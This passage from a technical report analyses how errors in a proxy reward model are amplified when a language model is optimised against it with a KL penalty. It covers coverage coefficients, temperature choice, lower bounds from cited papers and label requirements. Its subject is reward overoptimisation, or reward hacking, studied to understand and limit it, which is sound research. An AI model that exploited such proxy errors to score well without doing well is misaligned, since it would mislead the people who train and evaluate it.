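The same bound follows from a published result about hypothesis testing. In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) consider any quantity X between 0 and 1 and write kl(a, b) for the KL divergence between two yes/no events with probabilities a and b. They prove that

kl(E_π[X], E_π_ref[X]) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref).

To prove this, we draw a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and record only whether u ≤ X. That event has probability E_π[X] under π and E_π_ref[X] under the base distribution, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. A further simplification, which loses at most log 2, gives the formula above.

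| β | Coverage coefficient C | KL (nats) | Actual error under the policy | ε√C | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.0006 | 0.00015 | 0.0010 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 465 | 0.19 | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | 0.064 |
| 0.0362 | 249,000 | 6.2 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 0.025 | 996,000 | 13.8 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.05 |

These values are for the running example, where every reward error is 0 or 1, so the mean absolute error and mean squared error are equal and share one column. The KL bound is three times too high at β = 0.05 and vacuous at β = 0.025, because a squared error can't exceed 1 in this example. It also never falls below log 2/log(10⁶), or 0.050, even for the base policy. The version with kl has neither problem, and in this example it equals the true error at every β.

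No refinement removes the logarithm, however. The bound is useful only while KL is small compared with log(B²/ε²), which is 13.8 nats for ε²/B² = 10⁻⁶. Reducing the proxy's mean squared error by a factor of a million raises that to 27.6 nats. Suppose a policy is 10 nats from the base model, for instance because the KL per token averages 0.05 nats over 200 tokens. To guarantee a mean squared error below a tenth of B², the formula requires ε²/B² to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the sharper version requires about 10⁻⁴⁵. A policy within 10 nats of the base model could produce responses with the maximum error 10% of the time, even if the base model produces them with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁵.

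For the same reason, KL can be small even when the coverage coefficient C is enormous. A policy that raises a group's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 1% is only 0.4 nats from the base distribution, but its C is 10¹⁶. A large KL does imply a large C, because KL is never larger than log C.

Below a KL of about 0.005 nats, a cruder bound is tighter than the one in the table. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the mean of a quantity between 0 and B² to B²·√(KL/2), so the mean squared error is at most ε² + B²·√(KL/2). At β = 0.1 this gives 0.017, compared with 0.050 in the table. Mroueh (2024) applies the same inequality to rewards in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, and extends it to unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. In both cases the gain in mean reward grows at most like the square root of the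 KL divergence. The second term of the squared-error bound doesn't contain ε, so a better reward model doesn't shrink it.

The KL bound requires a maximum, but Mroueh points out that most reward models have none built in because they end in a linear layer. If the true reward is known to lie between 0 and R, clipping the proxy to the same interval gives B = R and never increases an error.

Another option is to change the measure of base error. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use the following quantity in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (with β for the parameter written t here):

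(1/t)·log E_π_ref[exp(t·Δ²)].

This measure is close to the mean squared error when t is near 0, and it rises toward the largest squared error of any response as t grows. Donsker–Varadhan with g = t·Δ² shows that the mean squared error under π is at most this measure plus KL/t. In the running example at β = 0.05, the bound with t = 10 is 0.0216, which equals the true value. But the measure is no easier to estimate, because a sample without bad responses still gives an estimate of zero.

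### What no algorithm can avoid

So far the policy was given. One might hope that a cleverer way of using the proxy would escape the factor √C. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove that it can't in general. Fix a prompt, a base policy, a base error ε² and a coverage level C* of at least 16 (and no higher than some policy can reach). For every algorithm that works from the base model and the proxy, there exist a proxy, a true reward with that base error, and a comparison policy with coverage at most C*, such that

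regret ≥ ¼·√(C*·ε²).

The proof gives the algorithm a proxy that is 0 for every response, so the proxy contains no information. The algorithm must still return some policy π. Only then does the proof choose the true reward, which it makes proportional to (π_c(y) − π(y))/π_ref(y) and scales so that the base error is exactly ε². Responses that the comparison policy favours get high rewards, and responses that the algorithm favours get low ones, with the largest deviations where the base probability is small. The regret is then

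ε·√(Σ (π_c(y) − π(y))²/π_ref(y)).

Two cases complete the argument. If the algorithm's policy is far from the base model, with a coverage coefficient above C*/8, the comparison policy is the base model and the sum is C(π) − 1, which is at least C*/16. Otherwise, the comparison policy is a mixture of the base model and the policy with the highest possible coverage coefficient, and the sum is at least C*/8.

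For ε = 0.001 and comparison policies with coverage coefficients up to a million, the unavoidable regret is 0.25. A policy that gives only responses from a group with base probability 10⁻⁶ has a coefficient of exactly a million. The result agrees with the earlier case, where no one can tell from the data which of two rare responses is excellent and which is terrible.

The theorem's proof uses a reward that averages to 0 under the base policy, so it has to be negative somewhere, but Huang and colleagues otherwise assume rewards between 0 and some maximum. Adding the same constant to both the proxy and the true reward fixes this if the deviations fit within that range. When ε√C* is much larger than the range, they don't fit, and the formula would then give more regret than is possible.

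### How real errors can be milder

"Worst case" here means that for each algorithm there is at least one true reward on which it does badly. In the proof, that reward is chosen after the algorithm's policy is fixed. The theorem doesn't show that the rewards people care about are of this kind.

Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality only if |Δ| is proportional to the density ratio, which for the tilt would mean that errors grow exponentially with the proxy reward. If the squared errors are uncorrelated with the ratio under the base distribution, then E_π_ref[w·Δ²] = 1·ε², and optimisation doesn't amplify the mean squared error. Real proxies presumably fall between these two cases. Optimisation pushes towards the first because the proxy reward includes the error. Of two responses with equal true reward, the tilt always favours the one that the proxy overrates more.

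A small change to the running example shows how far the bounds can exceed the actual error. Suppose half of the ordinary responses have a true reward of 0.4 and half 0.6, while the proxy still gives 0.5 to all of them. The policy at β = 0.05 stays the same because it depends only on the proxy. The base error rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01, almost all of it from errors unrelated to the density ratio. The actual mean absolute error under the policy is 0.12, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is now 2.2. The actual mean squared error is 0.031, but the cap gives 216. The KL bound, previously the loosest at this temperature, is 0.19 and is the only informative bound of the three.

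Bounding the ordinary and large errors separately gives a much tighter bound. The ordinary errors never exceed 0.1, so they contribute at most 0.1 to the mean absolute error under any policy. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the large errors adds at most 0.0216, for a total of 0.122. To use this bound, a developer would need to know that the large errors are confined to a group with a total base probability near 10⁻⁶, which base samples rarely reveal.

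### When the proxy learned from other data

Everything above measures error under the base distribution. But reward models are often trained on responses from other sources, such as earlier versions of the model or a mixture of several models, and on prompts unlike those in deployment. Tang and colleagues call this mismatch reward shift.

The same inequalities hold with the density ratio π/μ, where μ is the distribution that the reward model's training data came from, including the prompts. If L is the mean squared reward error under μ, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the mean absolute error under π by √(C_μ·L), where C_μ is the coverage coefficient relative to μ. Tang and colleagues apply this to the whole training objective. The KL penalty is the same for the proxy and the true reward, so it cancels, and the same quantity bounds the gap between the two objectives. If π gives responses that μ never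 contains, C_μ is infinite and there is no guarantee. This can happen with a proxy trained on other models' answers even at β → ∞, before any optimisation.

The bounds also separate the shift in prompts from the shift in responses. The factor √C_μ is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and half of those in deployment, with no other difference between the prompts. The prompt factor is then √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or about 5. If the policy's coverage coefficient is 465 on every prompt, the response factor is 21.6, and the product is 108. Separating the factors helps with diagnosis, since labelling more medical prompts would fix the prompt factor but not the response factor. The product can be a very pessimistic bound, though, because the response factor is the largest over all labelled prompts, so a single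 prompt on which the policy changed drastically can determine the factor for all of them.

Tang and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that preference data should come from nearer the policy's own distribution. A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. If a share c of the training distribution consists of responses from π, on the same prompts, then L is at least c·E_π[Δ²], and so

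E_π[Δ²] ≤ L/c.

If a share c = 10% of the training data comes from π, the mean squared error under π is at most ten times the training error, however far π is from the base model and however small β is. In the running example at β = 0.05, about 1 in 460 responses in this mixture would be bad, compared with 1 in a million base samples, so overrating them would visibly raise the proxy's training error. The guarantee covers only the policy that supplied the data. If the developer refits the proxy and optimises against it again, the new policy's density ratio to the old mixture is not capped at ten.

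## How the temperature sets the amplification

The change-of-measure bounds take the coverage coefficient C as given. When the policy is the tilted distribution, β and the base distribution of the proxy reward determine C. The temperature therefore controls the factor √C, which limits how far the mean absolute error can exceed ε.

### The coverage coefficient as a function of β

Let M(t) = E_π_ref[exp(t·r̂(y))]. This is the moment generating function of the proxy reward under the base distribution. The constant Z equals M(1/β), so the density ratio is exp(r̂(y)/β)/M(1/β). Squaring it and averaging over the base distribution gives

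C = M(2/β) / M(1/β)².

Aminian and colleagues derive this formula and prove that C never falls as β decreases (their β is this report's 1/β). As β → 0, C approaches 1 divided by the total base probability of the top-scoring responses, so a very small β allows a large amplification only if those responses are rare. In the running example, the limit is a million. If a checker instead gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to all others, and the base model is right 5% of the time, C can't exceed 20, even at β = 0.001.

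If proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, and no density ratio can exceed exp(R/β). A rare top-scoring response comes close to this limit if nearly all other responses score 0. The ceiling on C is a little lower. Since exp(r̂/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), Kantorovich's inequality gives

C ≤ cosh²(R/(2β)),

which is about exp(R/β)/4 for small β. For R = 1, this limits √C to 1.5 at β = 0.5, 74 at β = 0.1 and 11,000 at β = 0.05. Equality requires a base distribution with only the two extreme scores, at the crossover temperature, where each group has half the probability. The running example meets this condition at β = 0.0362, with a reward range of 0.5.

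A normally distributed proxy reward has no maximum, but its formulas are simple. If its variance under the base distribution is σ², the tilt raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The divergence and the coverage coefficient are

KL = σ²/(2β²) and C = exp(σ²/β²), so √C = exp(KL).

A policy 10 nats from the base model therefore permits an amplification of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With ε = 0.001σ, the bound on the mean absolute error is 22σ, while the gain in proxy reward is only 4.5σ. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence and raises √C to the fourth power. For example, √C is 1.6 at β = σ, 7.4 at β = σ/2 and about 3,000 at β = σ/4.

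The approximation KL ≈ σ²/(2β²) also holds for other reward distributions when the tilt is weak enough, but a rare group can make it fail at a weaker tilt. In the running example, the standard deviation of the proxy reward is 0.0005, so the formula predicts a divergence of 0.00005 nats at β = 0.05, but the actual divergence is 0.19 nats. The rule √C = exp(KL) fails too, since exp(0.19) is 1.2 and √C is 21.6. In general, √C is guaranteed only to be at least exp(KL/2).

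### The scale of the reward

Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal policy, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also shows. If the true and proxy rewards both double, as in a change of units, the base error ε² quadruples and ε doubles. Doubling β as well restores the original policy and leaves ε/β unchanged. Whether a base error of 0.01 is large therefore depends on the value of β in the same units. If only the proxy doubles, the policy changes as if β had halved, but the base error need not quadruple. If the proxy was perfect, doubling it raises the base error from zero to the mean square of the true reward.

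Developers often normalise rewards with statistics from the training distribution, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Subtracting the mean leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it and makes β easier to compare between reward models. The paper calls the principled choice of temperature an important open problem.

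The same β can also move the policy by very different amounts on different prompts. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. At β = 0.5, the policy is 0.5 nats from the base model on the first half and 8 nats on the second, for an average of 4.25 nats. If every prompt were at that average, the amplification √C would be about 70. But C is an average of density ratios, so the high-variance prompts dominate it, and √C over all prompts is about 2,100.

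The nominal β also understates the tilt if developers periodically replace the base model in the KL penalty with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this at temperature β have the same optimum as a single tilt at β/k. With a normally distributed proxy, five rounds of 0.4 nats each end 10 nats from the original base model, because the total KL divergence grows with the square of k. In the paper's experiments, resetting the base model and lowering β gave similar proxy rewards, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. The shared optimum can't explain this difference, so the paper looks to training dynamics for an explanation.

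### Unclaimed reward against trusted errors

With a perfect proxy, a smaller β never lowers the true reward. With an imperfect one, the choice involves a conflict, which a bound on the regret makes explicit. Since π̂ maximises the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, its proxy reward is at most β·KL(π_c‖π_ref) below that of any comparison policy π_c. Adding the error terms gives

regret ≤ β·KL(π_c‖π_ref) + ε√C(π̂) + ε√C(π_c).

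The first term is reward that the policy may miss because of the penalty, and it grows with β. The second covers the proxy's errors on the policy's responses, and it grows as β falls. The third doesn't depend on β.

The required β falls only slowly as the reward model's error shrinks. For proxy rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling on C keeps the second term below 0.05 if β is at least 1/(2 log(0.1/ε)). This minimum is 0.109 for ε = 0.001 and 0.043 for ε = 10⁻⁶, so reducing the error by a factor of a thousand reduces the minimum β by a factor of only 2.5. Against a comparison policy 10 nats from the base model, the first term is 1.09 at the larger β and 0.43 at the smaller. The guarantee is vacuous in the first case, because 1.09 exceeds the whole range of the reward, and weak in the second.

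*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reaches a similar logarithm from the amount of preference data. In its model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response is a sensible answer to a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, a policy within K nats of the base model can gain at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The paper concludes that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). With p = 1, this suggests a budget of 6.4 nats for M = 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats for M = 300,000. For a normally distributed proxy with the same σ, the corresponding temperatures are 0.28σ and 0.20σ. The independence assumption is very strong, because it means a comparison carries no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise.

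Training can also fail when β is too large or too small. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports a sweep of β on countdown, an arithmetic task, in which large values stalled learning, very small values made the policy collapse, and 0.001 worked best. Unstable updates can also cause such a collapse, so this sweep doesn't isolate the effect of reward errors.

### The four-response example

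Huang and colleagues use their case with two rare responses, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, to argue that the conflict can be unavoidable under a KL penalty. The full version has one prompt and four responses:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

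The two reward functions differ by 1 on each of two responses with a combined base probability of 1/n, so the base error ε² is 1/n. The comparison policy always gives the baseline response and has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so it is easy to match.

Write u = exp(1/(2β)). After the tilt, the relative weights are u for the baseline, u²/n for the bad response and 1 − 1/n for the other two together. The regret works out as

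½ · (u²/n + 1 − 3/n) / (u + u²/n + 1 − 1/n).

The term u²/n in the numerator comes from the bad response, and the rest comes almost entirely from filler that the tilt hasn't suppressed. For n = 10⁶, and therefore ε = 0.001, the values are:

| β | Regret from the bad response | Regret from filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.473 | below 0.00001 | 0.473 |
| 0.0362, or 1/(2 log n) | 0.250 | below 0.00001 | 0.250 |
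| 0.05 | 0.0108 | 0.00002 | 0.0108 |
| 0.0724, or 1/log n | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.5 | below 0.00001 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| β → ∞ | below 0.00001 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

At the crossover temperature for large n, β = 1/(2 log n), u equals n and the regret is about 1/4. Below that temperature, the regret rises towards 1/2. Increasing n doesn't reduce the regret if β stays at or below 1/(2 log n), even though the base error goes to zero.

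In this four-response example, β = 1/log n gives a favourable trade-off, although Huang and colleagues say that no choice of β does. At that β, u is √n, and the bad response and the filler each add about 1/(2√n) to the regret. The total is about 1/√n, which equals ε and is about as good as one could hope for. The range of β that works is narrow, since doubling β raises the regret to about 0.015. For the claim that every β fails, Huang and colleagues refer to a larger construction in their appendix.

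### Two prompts that need different temperatures

The larger construction, in the proof of their Proposition A.1, adds a second, equally common prompt. The base probabilities are the same on both. On the added prompt, the baseline response has a small reward ζ and every other response has reward 0. The proxy is exactly right there, so the only difficulty is that the reward gap is tiny. Huang and colleagues set

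ζ = log 2 / (2 log n).

The policy collects this reward reliably only if β is well below ζ. But ζ is less than 1/(2 log n), and any β of 1/(2 log n) or less makes the bad response take over on the original prompt. At any β above 1/(2 log n), the tilt multiplies the odds of the baseline response on the added prompt by less than exp(2ζ log n), which is 2. The odds start at 1, so they stay below 2. The policy therefore gives some other response at least a third of the time and loses at least ζ/3 on that prompt.

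The proposition therefore bounds the regret averaged over both prompts in two cases. The regret is at least 1/16 when β is at most 1/(2 log n), and at least log 2/(16 log n) when β is at least 1/(2 log n). Both bounds hold in the event that neither rare response appears in the preference data and the learner picks the wrong reward function, which has probability at least 0.06. Formally, the result concerns a variant of Rafailov and colleagues' method with an extra training term meant to prevent overoptimisation. In that event the term has the same value for both candidate policies, so it can't help the learner choose between them.

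1/log n is much larger than 1/√n only when n is large. With n = 10⁶, the best single β is about 0.07 and gives an average regret of 0.0057, compared with 0.001 for the original prompt alone. With n = 10¹², the best regret is still 0.0024, although ε has fallen from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. On the same instance, the chi-squared regularisation that Huang and colleagues propose has a regret of order 1/√n.

The argument depends on using one β for both prompts. A developer who could choose β separately would use a very small value on the added prompt, where the proxy is perfect, and 1/log n on the original one. But the developer would need to know where the proxy is reliable, and can't learn that from the preference data. The construction also changes with n, because ζ shrinks as the data grow, so it doesn't describe a fixed task on which the regret falls as slowly as 1/log n. Huang and colleagues note that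 it also doesn't prove that regret fails to vanish at larger β. Still, the score gap between good and bad responses varies across real prompts, so milder forms of the conflict are plausible.

### What a developer can measure

After training, the KL divergence is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log density ratio. With a normally distributed proxy at 10 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5, so 1,000 samples give a standard error of 0.14 nats. The variance of the proxy reward is also easy to estimate, and it equals the rate at which the mean proxy reward rises with 1/β. In the running example, the standard deviation of the proxy reward increases from 0.0005 under the base model to 0.25 at the crossover temperature. Such a jump as β falls is a warning that a new group of responses is gaining a large share of the policy's probability.

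The coverage coefficient C is much harder to estimate, because it averages the density ratio rather than its logarithm. In the normal case at 10 nats, the responses that dominate C have proxy rewards about 4.5 standard deviations above the policy's own mean. Only about one in 1,000 sampled responses is more than 3.1 standard deviations above that mean, and the responses below that level account for just 8% of C.

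Before training, a developer can reweight base samples to predict what a given β will do. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this takes about exp(KL) samples when the log density ratio stays close to its mean. At a KL of 10 nats, that is 22,000 samples, but allowing for one standard deviation of the log ratio raises the number to 1.9 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives similar lower limits on sample size for several divergences. The 8,192 responses per prompt in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* can't represent a tilt of more than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats.

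Estimating a rare group's probability takes more samples than one would expect from the overall KL divergence. To find the sample size needed for a particular event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the policy in the KL divergence with the policy conditioned on that event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines this result. For the bad group in the running example, the conditioned divergence is log(1/p) at every β. Estimating the group's probability after the tilt therefore takes on the order of a million base samples, even at β = 0.1, where the policy's KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0006 nats.

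It may also be impossible to tell from the samples that there are too few. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual check, which estimates the variance from the same samples, can pass long before the estimate is accurate. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate if this average is below, say, 0.01. But they give a counterexample in which the base distribution is uniform over N points and the new distribution puts half its probability on one of them. With N = 10⁶, the counterexample has the same density ratios as the running example at its crossover temperature. A set of 10,000 base responses has a 99% chance of containing no bad one. If it contains none, all the weights are equal and the largest share is 0.0001. The KL divergence is then estimated as 0 nats when it is really 6.2, and C as 1 when it is really about 250,000.

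True-reward labels on the same samples don't help either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calibrates the strength of optimisation once, on responses with known true and proxy rewards, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* calibrates its weights on samples from the base model. In the running example, every β looks equally good if the calibration set contains no bad response.

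## When the KL penalty is counted as part of the loss

Most of the bounds so far concern only a policy's true reward. Defenders of KL regularisation can reply that the training objective also penalises divergence from the base model. Under that objective, the policy should be compared with π*, the base model tilted by the true reward, and its loss is the KL-regularised regret, β·KL(π̂‖π*). Small reward errors cause surprisingly little regret of this kind.

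### The ratio of the two tilts

Both π̂ and π* multiply the base distribution by an exponential, so dividing one by the other cancels the base probability:

π̂(y)/π*(y) = exp(Δ(y)/β) / E_π*[exp(Δ/β)].

The denominator only normalises, so π̂ is π* tilted by the reward error. If all the errors lie within a band of width s, no response is more than exp(s/β) times as likely under π̂ as under π*. For s = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.65. It does not depend on how far both policies have moved from the base model, so even a coverage coefficient of a million does no harm if the errors are small everywhere.

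A small mean squared error under the base distribution doesn't guarantee such a band. The relevant quantity is the exponential moment of the error, which is the average of exp(Δ/β) under the same distribution. A response with base probability p contributes p·Δ² to the mean squared error but p·exp(Δ/β) to the exponential moment. In the running example at β = 0.05, the bad group contributes one millionth to the mean squared error and 485 to the exponential moment.

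Taking logarithms of the ratio and averaging over π̂ gives the regret:

β·KL(π̂‖π*) = E_π̂[Δ] − β log E_π*[exp(Δ/β)].

In the running example, the loss including the KL penalty is 0.020 at β = 0.05 and 0.84 at β = 0.025. At β = 0.025, the policy has lost nearly all its true reward, so the ordinary regret is 0.499, and the penalty adds β times 13.8 nats, or about 0.34.

### A loss that is second order in the error

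To see why small errors are cheap, move gradually from the true reward to the proxy. Let r_t = r* + tΔ for t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the tilt by r_t, and let

V(t) = β log E_π_ref[exp(r_t/β)],

which is the best regularised value attainable with reward r_t. Differentiating gives V′(t) = E_π_t[Δ] and V″(t) = Var_π_t(Δ)/β.

The ideal policy π* attains V(0). The policy π̂ attains V(1) when the proxy does the scoring, and switching to the true reward lowers its value by E_π̂[Δ], which is V′(1). The regret is therefore V(0) − V(1) + V′(1). This is the gap at t = 0 between V and its tangent at t = 1, and Taylor's theorem expresses it through the second derivative:

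regret = (1/β)·∫ t·Var_π_t(Δ) dt ≤ (1/(2β))·max over t of Var_π_t(Δ),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version without the factor ½ (their η is 1/β). Dandapanthula and colleagues build their choice of which responses to label on the sharper form.

The first-order term disappears because π* maximizes the objective, so a small step away from it in any direction barely lowers the objective. If errors stay within ±0.01 along the whole path and β = 0.1, the regret is at most 0.0005. An older argument, which only compares the mean errors under π̂ and π*, gives a bound of 0.02.

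Normal distributions give the most favourable case. If the true reward and the reward error are jointly normal under the base distribution, tilting shifts their means without changing their variances, so the regret is exactly Var(Δ)/(2β). For a proxy reward with standard deviation 1, an error with standard deviation 0.1, and a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model (so β = 0.224), the regret is 0.022, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the mean absolute error is about 2,200.

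The loss stays quadratic only while the errors are smaller than β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the base model and one is better by g, but we can't tell which from the data. The safest policy gives each a probability of one half, and its regret is β log cosh(g/(2β)), which is about g²/(8β) for small g and approaches g/2 for large g. At β = 0.1, the regret is 0.0005 for g = 0.02 and 0.43 for g = 1. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) and *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) both use this function to prove that no algorithm can avoid the change from quadratic to linear loss.

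The factor 1/β also appears, at least roughly, in experiments. Cho and Sun fitted a seven-feature reward to 1,000 simulated comparisons, with noise added to protect privacy, and computed the regret of the resulting tilt. The regret averaged 0.024 at β = 2, 0.043 at β = 1 and 0.070 at β = 0.5.

The bound's weakness is that it depends on the variance of the error along the path, which can be much larger than the variance under the base distribution. In the running example, the variance under the base distribution is 10⁻⁶, and using that value in the formula at β = 0.05 would give a regret of 0.00001. The actual regret is about 2,000 times larger because the variance rises to 0.021 along the path.

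At β = 0.025, even checking the variance at both end points is misleading. The variance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ under π* and 0.002 under π̂, but it reaches 0.25 about 85% of the way from π* to π̂. A constant error is harmless only if it is the same for all responses, and here someone who labelled responses from both policies would find that the proxy's error is almost always 0 on those from π* and almost always 1 on those from π̂.

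### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

With n labels, the mean squared error of a fitted reward typically shrinks like 1/n on the distribution that supplied the labels. A first-order loss then shrinks like 1/√n and a second-order loss like 1/(βn). Reducing the loss to a given level a therefore requires on the order of 1/a² labels in the first case and 1/(βa) in the second. For β = 0.1 and a = 0.001, that is a million labels versus ten thousand, ignoring constants and a factor that depends on the number of reward functions considered.

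The 2024 algorithm of Zhao and colleagues attains the faster rate in two stages. It first collects ratings on base responses, fits a reward by least squares and computes the tilt. It then collects ratings on responses from that intermediate policy, refits the reward to both batches and tilts the base model again. The first stage only has to bring every reward error below β. After that, no tilt on the path gives any response more than e⁴ (about 55) times its probability under the intermediate policy, so the second batch measures the error on the responses that those tilts are likely to produce. The paper also proves that on some problems every algorithm needs at least on the order of min(1/(βa), 1/a²) ratings.

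The first stage needs on the order of D²/β² labels, where D² is the largest squared difference between two candidate rewards on a single response, divided by their mean squared difference under the base distribution. If the reward is linear in d features and the base responses cover those features well, D² can be about d. If the reward of one response gives no information about the others, D² is one over the smallest base probability. In the running example, D² is then a million, and the first stage needs on the order of 400 million labels at β = 0.05. The second stage needs about 20,000 for a = 0.001. The fast rate therefore applies after the learner has found and labelled the bad group, and the failure happens before that. When the labels are comparisons, both stages also need more labels, by a factor exponential in the range of the reward.

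Much of the later work studies how little coverage is enough. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) use only labels on base responses and show that these need to cover just one policy, π*. Their upper bound is of order D*²/(βa), where D*² averages the quantity behind D² over the responses of π*. Their lower bound multiplies the smaller of 1/(βa) and 1/a² by a cap on the density ratio of π*, so covering π* is necessary as well as sufficient. They acknowledge that the bounds, which use different measures of coverage, don't perfectly match. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) restates the conclusion and notes that the coefficient for covering one policy is typically much smaller than the one for covering all policies.

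The sufficiency result doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model, because it relies on an algorithm that subtracts an uncertainty allowance from each fitted reward so that, with high probability, no response is overrated. If Δ is never positive, moving from the true reward to the proxy shifts probability away from the most underrated responses, so the mean squared error along the path is largest at π*. The regret is then at most E_π*[Δ²]/β, and the labels only have to be informative about responses drawn from π*.

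In the running example, π* almost never gives a bad response, so the data cover it almost perfectly. An algorithm of this kind would lower its reward estimate for the bad group because there is little evidence about it. The unadjusted proxy still fails. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) constructs another one-step problem where tilting by the unadjusted estimate fails even though the data cover π*. It also cites a result that unadjusted estimates suffice for comparison data, but the guarantee includes a factor exponential in the reward range divided by β. For a range of 1 and β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million.

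Huang and colleagues' four-response case is consistent with the positive result. Their KL-regularised learner fails against a well-covered policy, but that policy is the baseline, not π*. At β = 1/(2 log n), π* gives the good rare response about half the time, which is n times its base probability. Covering π* would take far more comparisons than the n in their example.

Collecting labels on the policy's own responses removes the need for the coverage condition. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) add the uncertainty allowance instead of subtracting it, and collect a new label from the current policy in every round. If Δ is never negative, the mean squared error along the path is largest at π̂, the policy that supplies the next response to be labelled. The total regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.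 This requires labelling overrated responses as they appear, which doesn't happen when the reward model is fixed.

The reversed KL divergence, averaged under the base distribution, gives similar results. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains the 1/a rate with this penalty and shows that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

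### Several steps, and very small or large penalties

The same structure carries over to problems with many decisions in a row. Liu uses the fact that the regularised regret of a policy is β times the KL divergence between its whole trajectories and those of the optimal policy. With K pairs of a situation and an action, and rewards that matter over about H steps, the number of samples needed is of order

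K·H³/(a·max{a, β}),

plus a start-up cost of order K·H. Earlier fast rates grew like H⁵. Liu proves that no algorithm can do better over a wide range of a, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulation with H = 40, the regret fell like 1/√N until the number N of samples per pair reached about H³/β², and like 1/N after that.

This guarantee relies on sampling every pair, including those that the base policy almost never reaches. Liu also takes the rewards as known and has the learner estimate where each action leads. In text generation, by contrast, the result of adding a token is known and the reward is uncertain. The theorem therefore confirms that the loss is second order over many steps, but it doesn't establish how many labels a reward model needs. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies multi-step learning from recorded data, where coverage matters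 again.

The fast rate also depends on treating the KL penalty as part of the goal. A developer who cares only about true reward, and wants to come within a of a comparison policy 10 nats from the base model, has to keep β at or below a/10, because the penalty alone can reduce true reward by as much as 10β. That makes 1/(βa) at least 10/a². Liu makes the same point for many steps.

At the other extreme, a strong penalty makes regret small without any learning. With one step and rewards between 0 and 1, the base model's KL-regularised regret is at most 1/(8β), which is 0.05 at β = 2.5.

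### The penalty as insurance against a worst-case reward

A different defence of the KL penalty makes no mention of labels. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) show in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that a policy which is optimal for a regularised objective is also optimal for a reward chosen by an adversary. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which rewards the adversary may choose (their β is 1/β here). For the KL penalty, they are all rewards r′ with

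E_π_ref[exp((r̂ − r′)/β)] ≤ 1.

The proof is short. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to (r̂ − r′)/β and multiply by β:

E_π[r̂ − r′] ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_π_ref[exp((r̂ − r′)/β)].

For every r′ in the set the last term is at most zero, so

E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is the training objective. For any policy π, the reward r′ = r̂ − β log(π/π_ref) belongs to the set and makes the inequality an equality. The objective is therefore the lowest expected reward π can get under any reward function in the set, and π̂ maximises it.

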